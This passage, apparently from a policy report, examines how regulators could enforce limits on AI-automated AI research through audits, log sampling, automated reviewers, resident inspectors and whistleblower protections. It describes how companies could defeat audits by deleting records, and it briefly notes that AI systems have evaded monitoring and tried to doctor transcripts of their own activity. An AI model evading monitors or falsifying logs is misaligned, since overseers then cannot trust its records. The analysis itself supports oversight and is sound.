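| Code changes | Which agents' changes went into the next model's training run | A change credited to an employee matches the output of an agent session |
| Experiment records | Which experiments ran, including failures, and what they led to | The numbering jumps from 4,120 to 4,175 |
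| Dates for each model | When it moved from research to staff use | Forty engineers had access three weeks before the declared date |

The last row matters most for the waiting period, but the date may be hard to determine because a new model may go first to a few researchers for testing, then to one team, then to everyone. The auditor can reconstruct this rollout from the dates on which accounts gained access, the number of daily users, and the first session in which the model did ordinary research work rather than being tested. Internal code names complicate the search, so the auditor also needs a list that matches each name to a saved model file. Brundage and colleagues suggest using statistical signatures of a model's output to confirm that the audited model is the one in use. The same technique could expose a new model running under an old one's name.

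An auditor can't read a whole quarter of agent sessions, so they draw a sample and trace each item from the original request to its result. Provenance records make this much faster. The auditor then interviews the people behind the sampled experiments, separately and without their managers. It helps to ask who had the idea before showing anyone the log. If a researcher remembers proposing an experiment that first appears in an agent's transcript, the auditor has a discrepancy to investigate. Interviews with staff from several departments also show whether people follow the written policy.

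Next, with the company's agreement, the auditor could test the controls by instructing an agent to start a small training run without approval. If the run starts, the permission controls do not work. If the system blocks it but the attempt is missing from the logs, the logs are incomplete.

Finally, the auditor sends the company a draft so that it can correct factual errors, and keeps a record of any objections the company raises. Brundage and colleagues want the final report to give the scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. A regulator can act more easily on a specific finding, such as "In 3,000 randomly chosen sessions, we found two in which an agent used the new model for research before the permitted date", than on a statement that controls were "broadly adequate".

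### What each level of access supports

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels according to how confident an auditor can be. The conclusions in this table adapt their examples to internal use.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor could conclude | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through a programming interface; some documents and interviews | The company's account of its internal use has no glaring contradictions | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
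| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, compute records, decision records, interviews across departments | Staff followed the approval rules in the records sampled | Breaches outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | No training run above an agreed size went undeclared | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
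| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | The company complied, even allowing for determined cheating | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Auditors at levels 1 and 2 may find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. This seriously limits their use in enforcing a ban, because a company that knowingly breaks one will probably hide it. Level 1 auditors mostly take the company's word, while level 2 auditors assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them. A level 2 audit could catch a developer whose teams ignored the approval rules, but it might miss a separate project with its own undisclosed model.

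Level 3 is therefore the lowest level that suits a ban on a company with a strong motive to cheat. Even at Level 3, the conclusion about training runs covers only runs above the agreed size, so the auditor would still need agent logs to look for small experiments.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large developer, because qualified auditors and working technology are harder to obtain.

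### How many records to read

As with re-running a sample of jobs, the chance of finding a breach in randomly chosen records depends on how common breaches are and how many records the auditor reads:

**Chance of seeing at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Here *p* is the share of records that show a breach and *n* is the number of records in the sample. If 1 record in 1,000 shows a breach, a sample of 3,000 has a 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one such record. Comparing 500 jobs, as in the earlier example of a chief executive's statement, would have only a 39% chance.

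| Share of records that show a breach | Records needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The required sample size is almost the same whether the company has one million records or one billion, so sampling is practical even at a large developer. If 3,000 sampled records show no breach, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the company's records do. But a company with a million agent sessions a quarter could still have hundreds of breaches.

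The calculation fails if the set of records is incomplete. Suppose 1,000 of the million sessions show a breach and the company deletes 900 of those before the audit. The rate among the remaining records falls to about 1 in 10,000, and a sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including one. If the company deletes all 1,000, the auditor could read every remaining record and find no breach. Random losses do much less harm, because a faulty server that lost 2% of all sessions would leave the breach rate about the same.

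The auditor should therefore test whether the records are complete before sampling them for breaches. To do this, the auditor takes entries from a different source, such as bills for internal model use or the cluster's job schedule, and asks for the log that matches each one. If 1% of agent activity has no log, checking 300 randomly chosen entries gives a 95% chance of finding a gap. This works only if the other source is complete, so records held by another firm are especially useful. A company could also run a secret project on chips that appear in none of its systems, which is one reason to check chips separately.

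The formula makes two further assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the auditor recognises every breach they read. If they recognise only half of the breaches, the sample has to double to about 6,000 records. The second is that each record is drawn separately from the whole company. Suppose the company has 1,000 projects of equal size, one of them prohibited, and the auditor reads 100 records from each of 30 randomly chosen projects. The auditor still reads 3,000 records, but has only a 3% chance of reaching the prohibited project.

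Auditors can improve their odds of finding a breach by concentrating on the riskiest records. If all 1,000 breaches fall among the 10,000 sessions that touched the next model's training code, 1 in 10 of those sessions contains a breach, and a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Auditors should still draw part of their sample from the other sessions, because staff who know where auditors look can move prohibited work elsewhere.

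### Automated review

Software could read every record instead of a sample. Scher proposes that an AI system screen all production and research code at high-risk organisations, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents. It would report only findings relevant to compliance, such as that a piece of code contains a new training algorithm, without showing inspectors the algorithm. For a ban on AI-driven development, a report might say that an agent launched a training run without approval, and give the session number and time. The company would keep its methods private unless it chose to show the inspector the full record to dispute the finding.

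Suppose the software catches 90% of the 1,000 breaching sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,000. It would flag about 1,900 sessions, nearly half of them correctly. An auditor who read all the flagged sessions would see 900 breaches, compared with about three in a random sample of 3,000 sessions.

Scher identifies two difficulties for inspectors, who must be able to verify that the right review takes place every time it should and that the reviewing system is competent and hard to trick. To check that reviews take place, they could compare the number of sessions the system reviewed with the number in the billing records. To test its competence, they could plant invented violations and count how many it reports. Since AI systems have sometimes evaded monitoring, the reviewing system should be unable to alter the logs it reads.

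Anthropic has tried something similar on itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and had it review the company's risk report. This suggests that a developer can connect such a reviewer to its records without much difficulty. The review would be weak evidence for a regulator, because the company chose the reviewer, trained it and controlled what it could see. An enforcer would want to choose the model and write the instructions itself.

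### Registering research plans in advance

An auditor can judge an experiment more easily if the company described it beforehand. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with the authorities, who would screen the plans for prohibited work, perhaps automatically. Universities already submit studies of human subjects to review boards, and drug companies submit clinical trial plans, though both processes are much slower than automated screening could be.

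Registration mainly prevents accidental breaches, but it also makes them harder to excuse. If prohibited research takes place after registration becomes compulsory, either the authorities misjudged the plan or the company avoided registration, which is itself a clear violation. The auditor can compare the register with the experiment tracker and ask about every run that isn't part of a registered plan.

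Scher acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. A project to make safety tests run faster might produce a method that also speeds up training. Agents can also propose and launch experiments faster than anyone could approve individual plans. A regulator could instead register whole projects and require an amendment when the purpose changes or when an agent takes over a decision that the plan assigned to a person. A plan as broad as "improve training efficiency" should not count, because almost any experiment would fit it.

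### Permanent inspectors

By the time an audit of the last quarter starts, some of the evidence may be gone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids this delay by keeping full-time resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant, where they have observed daily operations since 1978. Scher proposes similar auditors for AI developers and ranks them second among twelve mechanisms for declared organisations, behind automated code review.

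A resident inspector could attend the meetings where staff approve large training runs, see each change to the permission list as it happens, and copy logs before the company deletes them. Staff could also ask the inspector when they were unsure about a rule. But the inspector could learn little by walking around the office, because AI agents work through the night on machines elsewhere. The inspector would mostly watch live records and choose which to investigate, probably with help from the automated reviewer.

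Long audits also help keep conclusions current. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A resident inspector would see when staff started using a new model and could revisit the conclusion at once.

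The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already embedding external evaluators. In November the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on the conditions such evaluators should work under. Embedding evaluators resembles resident inspection, but NRC inspectors work for a government agency with legal powers over the plant, while a private evaluator generally depends on an agreement with the developer. Khanna's bill would come closer to the nuclear model, because the auditors inside each lab would report directly to the new federal agency.

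Inspectors who spend years at one company may also come to share its point of view. A regulator could limit this risk by rotating inspectors and having a second team re-examine some of their work.

### What outside reviewers have seen so far

METR has carried out the best-documented outside reviews of how developers assess their internal models. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risks. For that review, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, answered questions in writing, and let METR interview key employees.

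Anthropic again shared the unredacted text for a March 2026 review of sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, and answered more than two dozen questions. The public version left out five passages. METR (2026) also judged the redactions, including whether it agreed with the company's reasons for them. This is a useful precedent for enforcement, because readers who can't see a passage can still learn whether an outsider thought the company had good reason to hide it.

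Another review that spring dealt more directly with what a ban would cover. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

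Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five in direct messages, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue and expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR also warned that employees might feel pressure to give reassuring answers in a private conversation. It had no reason to think this had happened, but it saw only summaries of the messages.

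This case shows the value of access, since readers of the public report could not have discovered the miscounted answer. But METR did not read the original messages, which an auditor enforcing a law would need to do. The case also supports having outsiders interview employees, because Anthropic had followed up only with those whose answers implied a higher risk.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research by Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that people had used the model publicly for months without any credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Reviewers would have no such public record for a model that was never released.

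Anthropic also kept control over publication. A nondisclosure agreement let it redact sensitive information, and because the process was a pilot, it could veto the review. It did neither, and it let METR disclose throughout that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto, though its October 2026 assessment showed that a company can withhold a lot through redactions alone.

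All these reviews tested a company's assessment of its own models or research, and none looked for violations of a law. An auditor enforcing a ban would have to start from the company's raw records and would need a legal right to access them.

### The auditors that six companies have promised

In the White House Accord, the six signatories agreed to work with an "independent external auditor" who would assess whether their internal controls were working. Each would also set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. The text left open the possibility of turning these steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

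The accord had no dates until December 3, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. All six agreed that by December 31 they would form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timeline for technical controls. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to convene an independent board committee by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that no deadline applies to the auditors' work. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an auditor on December 31, even if the audit never finished.

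These audits also check for something different from what a ban would prohibit. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls that monitor models' alignment and ensure that they do not access systems "in unexpected ways". An agent that designs the next model with its managers' full approval accesses only the systems they expect it to, so an auditor could find that every control worked without asking how much research the agents had done. Still, the auditors will need to understand how each company logs its agents and sets their permissions, and a later law could build on that work.

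### Independence and licensing

Money is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence. Auditors whose pay does not depend on their findings may still soften a report to win the next contract. In other industries, rules treat a client as a potential threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose only clients were the six signatories, all paying the same amount, would earn almost 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues recognise that such limits may be too low for an industry with so few large developers. They recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the companies.

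Donations avoid some of these problems. METR is funded by donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, though developers have given it free access to models. Critics object to other ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum share funders and staff with each other and with the industry, and cites a member organisation's chief executive who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have financed much AI safety work. Such links do not show that any finding was wrong. So few people are qualified that a rule excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer or its critics might leave nobody to do the work.

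The forum's own independence standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on results. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A developer could also influence an evaluator by controlling future access. This is the most serious problem for enforcement because it affects even evaluators who take no money from the company. A law could remove it by letting the regulator appoint the auditor and guaranteeing access regardless of the last report's findings.

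Someone also has to decide which firms are qualified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors and sees a "giant loophole" in the White House deal. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from a requirement to use accredited auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation and a body like the one that has overseen auditors of listed American companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The proposed body would inspect auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

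Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks in September about a different kind of body, an industry organisation that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks followed a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Tests before deployment would not reveal how a company had already used a model in its own research. If the same body licensed auditors of internal use, the companies under audit would have a say in who could audit them, unless the government controlled the body's standards and appointments.

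## Protecting and rewarding insiders who report

Insiders matter most where the suspect controls the evidence. If a company's experiment numbers jump from 4,120 to 4,175, an auditor can tell that 54 records may be missing. Someone who worked on those experiments may know what they tested, who deleted the records and where a copy survives. Auditors can interview staff, but they tend to ask about what they already suspect. An employee who comes forward can tell them about a model that nobody outside the team had heard of.

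The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 argued that experts who warn of risks need stronger protection because models are complex and opaque and regulators do little to oversee their development. Scher adds that, unlike some other ways of checking on researchers, whistleblowing is minimally invasive and hard for governments to use for repression.

### The path of a report

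Suppose Becker's waiting period has become law, and an engineer notices that agents are using a new model to write its successor's training code three weeks before the law allows it.

An insider can report a breach only if she recognises it. She may know a model's code name but not when its waiting period ends. SB 53 requires companies to tell certain staff about their whistleblower rights, but doesn't require them to explain what the law forbids. The training Scher proposes for researchers would also cover how to report a breach.

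Her manager is the obvious person to tell, but may have approved the early use. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. Under the statute (full text on FindLaw), the company must give the person who reported monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with those accused in the report.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* expects companies to be able to identify many anonymous reporters, and notes that the law doesn't explicitly stop them from trying. If only six people had access to the new model, the company would know the reporter was probably one of them. Agent logs could narrow the list, because an engineer who searches them to confirm her suspicion leaves a record of the search. LawAI also notes that the reporting channel might be run by the company's own lawyers, whose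 duty is to the company.

If the company doesn't act on an insider's report, she has to decide whether to take it outside. Contracts and money have stopped people from doing so before. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after media coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

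SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent protected reports, but it can't remove every financial reason not to report. An engineer who owns shares in her employer may lose money if her report leads to a large fine or halts a training run, even if nobody retaliates against her.

Outsiders know little about how companies handle such reports. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 requires companies to give notices to staff but not to publish their policies.

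To be protected, the engineer also has to report to the right recipient. SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list private evaluators, which matters if enforcement depends on them.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows the risk insiders face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by supporters of whistleblowers, reports that another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says he was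 told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

OpenAI said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It isn't clear from the public evidence who is right. But the researchers feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak. An auditor can learn little from employees who think they could be fired for answering candidly, so a law that relies on private auditors should protect employees who talk to those auditors.

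Some insiders go public instead. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher publicly raised concerns about AI escaping human control, and lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

The Attorney General's office needs someone who can understand the reports it receives, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* says the office has announced plans to hire an AI expert. The article also cites research showing that companies improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not require the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential.

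If the company then fires the engineer, she can sue. She must show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps when the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal, because without it the employee would have to prove what her managers were thinking. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

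The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53. The threat of damages in a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

### Who is protected, and for reporting what

| | California | European Union | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees; for dangers that break no law, only those responsible for critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and job applicants; also relatives and colleagues at risk of retaliation | AI employees; a version from June 2026 also names contractors |
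| Subjects | Breaches of law; catastrophic risks | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security |
| Recipients | Managers, certain colleagues and government bodies | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases | People inside the company and government bodies |

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that last-minute amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. LawAI finds the remaining definition of eligible staff unclear. Those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. The engineers who watch agents train the next model might not qualify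 under either reading. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that such limits may discourage employees with reasonable concerns from reporting them.

California's Labor Code doesn't protect contractors, which is the larger omission because AI companies often hire them for safety tests and even for management. LawAI thinks a court might treat a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract as an employee, but an outside adviser would have a weaker claim. New York's general whistleblower law is broader. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects warnings about dangers to the public even when no law has been broken.

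The engineer in the example most needs to know whether the law would protect her for reporting a breach of a self-improvement rule. In California it mostly would, because the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes an employer has broken the law and tells a government agency. If Becker's bill passed, she could report directly to the Office of Emergency Services without having to argue that anyone was in danger. The general whistleblower law would also protect Californian employees who reported a breach of Khanna's federal ban.

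The anonymous channel is less certain to cover the compute cap. SB 53 requires companies to accept anonymous reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53. If legislators put the cap in a different chapter of state law and didn't extend the channel to it, a company could refuse anonymous reports about the cap.

Until such a rule exists, an employee who reports that agents are running most of a company's research is not reporting a crime. She would need to connect her report to something the law already covers, such as a false statement about the company's safety framework. An employee in the protected group could instead argue that the research created a catastrophic risk, though LawAI notes that a danger of 49 deaths would fall below the Act's threshold. A broken promise under the voluntary White House Accord would not be enough by itself.

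The European Commission opened an encrypted online tool in November 2025 that lets people who work with a model provider anonymously report suspected breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office. The EU Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report such breaches from retaliation since August 2, 2026. The AI Act doesn't limit AI-driven AI development, but an insider could use the tool to report that a company's Model Report misstated how the company used the model in development. The Directive's protection would probably help few of the people best placed to know, since most frontier developers employ their researchers in the United States.

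The US has no single federal whistleblower law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (wtfvote.us, 2025) lists no later action. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, wrote to the committee's chairman in support.

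In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. Progress on AI safety has been slow in the Senate, where Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two other bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

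Grassley's bill would help most with research that is dangerous but lawful. An employee would need reasonable grounds to believe that a danger was "substantial and specific", a standard that federal law has long applied to government workers. The bill would also bar companies from making staff agree in advance to settle disputes in private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far, though they want Congress to fill its gaps.

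### Paying people to report

Protection at best leaves an employee no worse off for reporting. Under a programme created by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the SEC rewards whistleblowers with 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects. Scher proposes this programme as a direct model for AI and reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion. For covert government projects, Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

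Such a programme works only if the fines are large. The SEC pays an award only when sanctions exceed $1 million, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation would not qualify. Even without that threshold, an award at the SEC's rates of 10% to 30% would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the equity that Kokotajlo risked. To pay $2 million, a regulator would have to collect $20 million at the 10% rate, or about $6.7 million at the 30% rate. A fine of 3% of revenue on a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would produce an award of $150 million to $450 million. If the likely outcome is an order to stop a project, with no fine, legislators would need to fund a fixed reward with public money.

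Research on corporate fraud suggests that rewards encourage employees to report. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that, as a result of reporting, they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

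Tips expose a still larger share of cases in surveys of fraud inside organisations. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in 2024 that tips had exposed 43% of the 1,921 cases it examined, and that more than half of those tips came from employees. But in many of these cases the employer was the victim and wanted to know about the fraud. A developer that breaks a ban on purpose would not welcome such tips, so the lower figures from the study of corporate fraud are probably the better guide.

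Employees of AI developers can already claim a reward in one situation. If their company deceives investors about how much of its research is automated, they can report the deception to the SEC as securities fraud.

### False and strategic reports

Rewards also attract bad reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. A new AI regulator would have fewer experts than the SEC to sort through its tips.

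Suppose a state office receives 300 reports a year, 15 of which are true, and a full investigation takes 40 hours. Investigating every report would take 12,000 hours, the work of about six people. The office could first ask for a detail it can check, such as a session number, a model's code name or the date of a launch. If 12 of the true reports and 30 of the false ones contain a detail that matches the company's records, the office has 42 cases to investigate, of which 29% are true, compared with 5% before. It should still keep the other reports, because a second insider may later confirm one of them.

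Insiders may also report out of self-interest. An employee who expects to be fired might file a report to gain legal protection. Someone hoping for a bigger award could wait while the breach and the likely fine grow. An employee could even create a breach by telling an AI agent to launch a prohibited experiment, then report the company for it. The SEC's rules address similar problems by reducing awards for unreasonable delay and paying nothing for sanctions based on conduct the whistleblower planned or started. The agent's log would help expose a staged breach, since it should show whose request led to the launch.

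A bad motive doesn't make a report false. An engineer who is angry about a missed promotion may still give the right session number, and a regulator can check her claim against the log. The regulator should therefore treat a report as grounds for demanding records, and rely on those records to prove the breach.

SB 53 lets employees use the anonymous channel if they report in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause to believe" what they reported. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the Act if the company punishes them. This risk is greater for a junior engineer who sees only part of a project than for a senior one.

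### Fewer people who would know

Protections and rewards for insiders only help if someone inside the company knows about the breach, which becomes less likely as AI agents take over the work. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI researcher, said that people at AI companies now act like managers of AI employees. If the companies fully automate research, he expects people to be more like a board of directors, dependent on explanations that AI systems write for them.

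The table shows how much the number of witnesses matters, assuming that each person who knows about a breach decides independently whether to report it.

| People who know | Each has a 5% chance of reporting | Each has a 20% chance | Each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 88% |
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |

With 40 witnesses, a regulator can expect a report even if each has only about a 5% chance of reporting. If agents replace all but three of them, each of the three would need about a 50% chance to make a report as likely. Better protection and larger rewards could raise each person's chance of reporting, but probably not tenfold. The real figures may also be lower than the table suggests, because colleagues influence each other. If a company fires one person for speaking, the rest may all stay quiet.

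The remaining witnesses may also understand less of what they see. Kokotajlo quoted OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore and struggles to engage deeply with the model's explanations. A researcher in that position could unknowingly approve a prohibited experiment, then tell an inspector in good faith that nothing was wrong. Kokotajlo also warned that AI systems have already tried to doctor transcripts of their own activity, so the model's explanations and its logs might both be misleading.

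A regulator could require a minimum number of witnesses. For each large training project, the company might have to name ten people from different teams who read a sample of the original code and agent logs every month. They would need to know the rules, as employees who sign joint statements of compliance do, and have a direct line to the regulator. Reading logs would take time away from research, but it would keep a group of people able to recognise a breach.

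Leaders can also make reporting easier. Scher cites a 1973 order in which CIA director James Schlesinger told all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. A law could require chief executives to send their staff a similar order, so that an engineer who came forward would be following instructions.

Once agents have taken over the experiments, people outside research may become more important witnesses. Technicians who install chips, accountants who pay for rented computers and security staff who control access to buildings will still see parts of a hidden project. They may not know what the chips are for, but they can report that a cluster exists and is missing from the company's declarations. Some will work for contractors, and California's whistleblower law doesn't protect contract workers.

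## What can be inferred without the developer's cooperation

If no insider comes forward and the company lets no auditor in, investigators can observe only its products, spending, demand for chips and electricity, and staff's public remarks. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations start by estimating research headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources. Every such signal also has innocent explanations.

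| Signal | What it might look like if AI were doing the research | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model releases | Models arrive faster, and each is still a large improvement | Smaller updates under new names; pressure from competitors |
| Capability gains | Models improve more than known compute and staff would predict | A researcher's good idea; better data; experiments that outsiders didn't know about |
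| Headcount and hiring | Research output grows while the research staff stays the same size or shrinks | Use of contractors; purchase of another company's technology |
| Securities filings | Spending on research compute rises much faster than researchers' pay | Larger training runs; higher chip prices; new accounting categories |
| Power use and chip purchases | Capacity grows much faster than customer demand | Building ahead of demand; renting chips to other companies |
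| Staff statements | Employees describe agents that choose and run experiments | Promotion aimed at investors or recruits |

Release dates are the easiest of these signals to collect, but they reveal little. A company can make several variants from one large training run, so Google DeepMind's release of four Gemini 4 variants in five weeks does not necessarily mean that its development suddenly accelerated. Hiring is as ambiguous as headcount, because a company that stops advertising for junior researchers may simply have less money.

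Staff statements can be more specific. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's Sam Altman, who expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who said some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. Altman's remark is a forecast and shows only what OpenAI is aiming for. Amodei's describes current practice, but only in coding. A ban would probably end such remarks, but their absence would be weak evidence of a violation, because lawyers at a law-abiding company would also tell staff to say less.

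### Estimating compute from money and electricity

Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its compute between research and customers in 2024. OpenAI owned very little compute that year, so its cloud bills covered nearly everything it used. Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents OpenAI had shared with investors, which gave annual costs of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them.

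| Use of compute in 2024 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Research and development | $5 billion |
| – Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion |
| – Everything else, including experiments and unreleased models | About $4.5 billion |
| Inference, mainly for customers | $1.8 billion |

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the price per chip-hour. Its estimates ranged from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 an hour. The low figures give a cost of about $130 million and the high ones about $1.2 billion, though all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. For other models, Epoch AI estimated the training compute in FLOP and converted it into a cost. Its range for the video model Sora Turbo ran from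 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 100.

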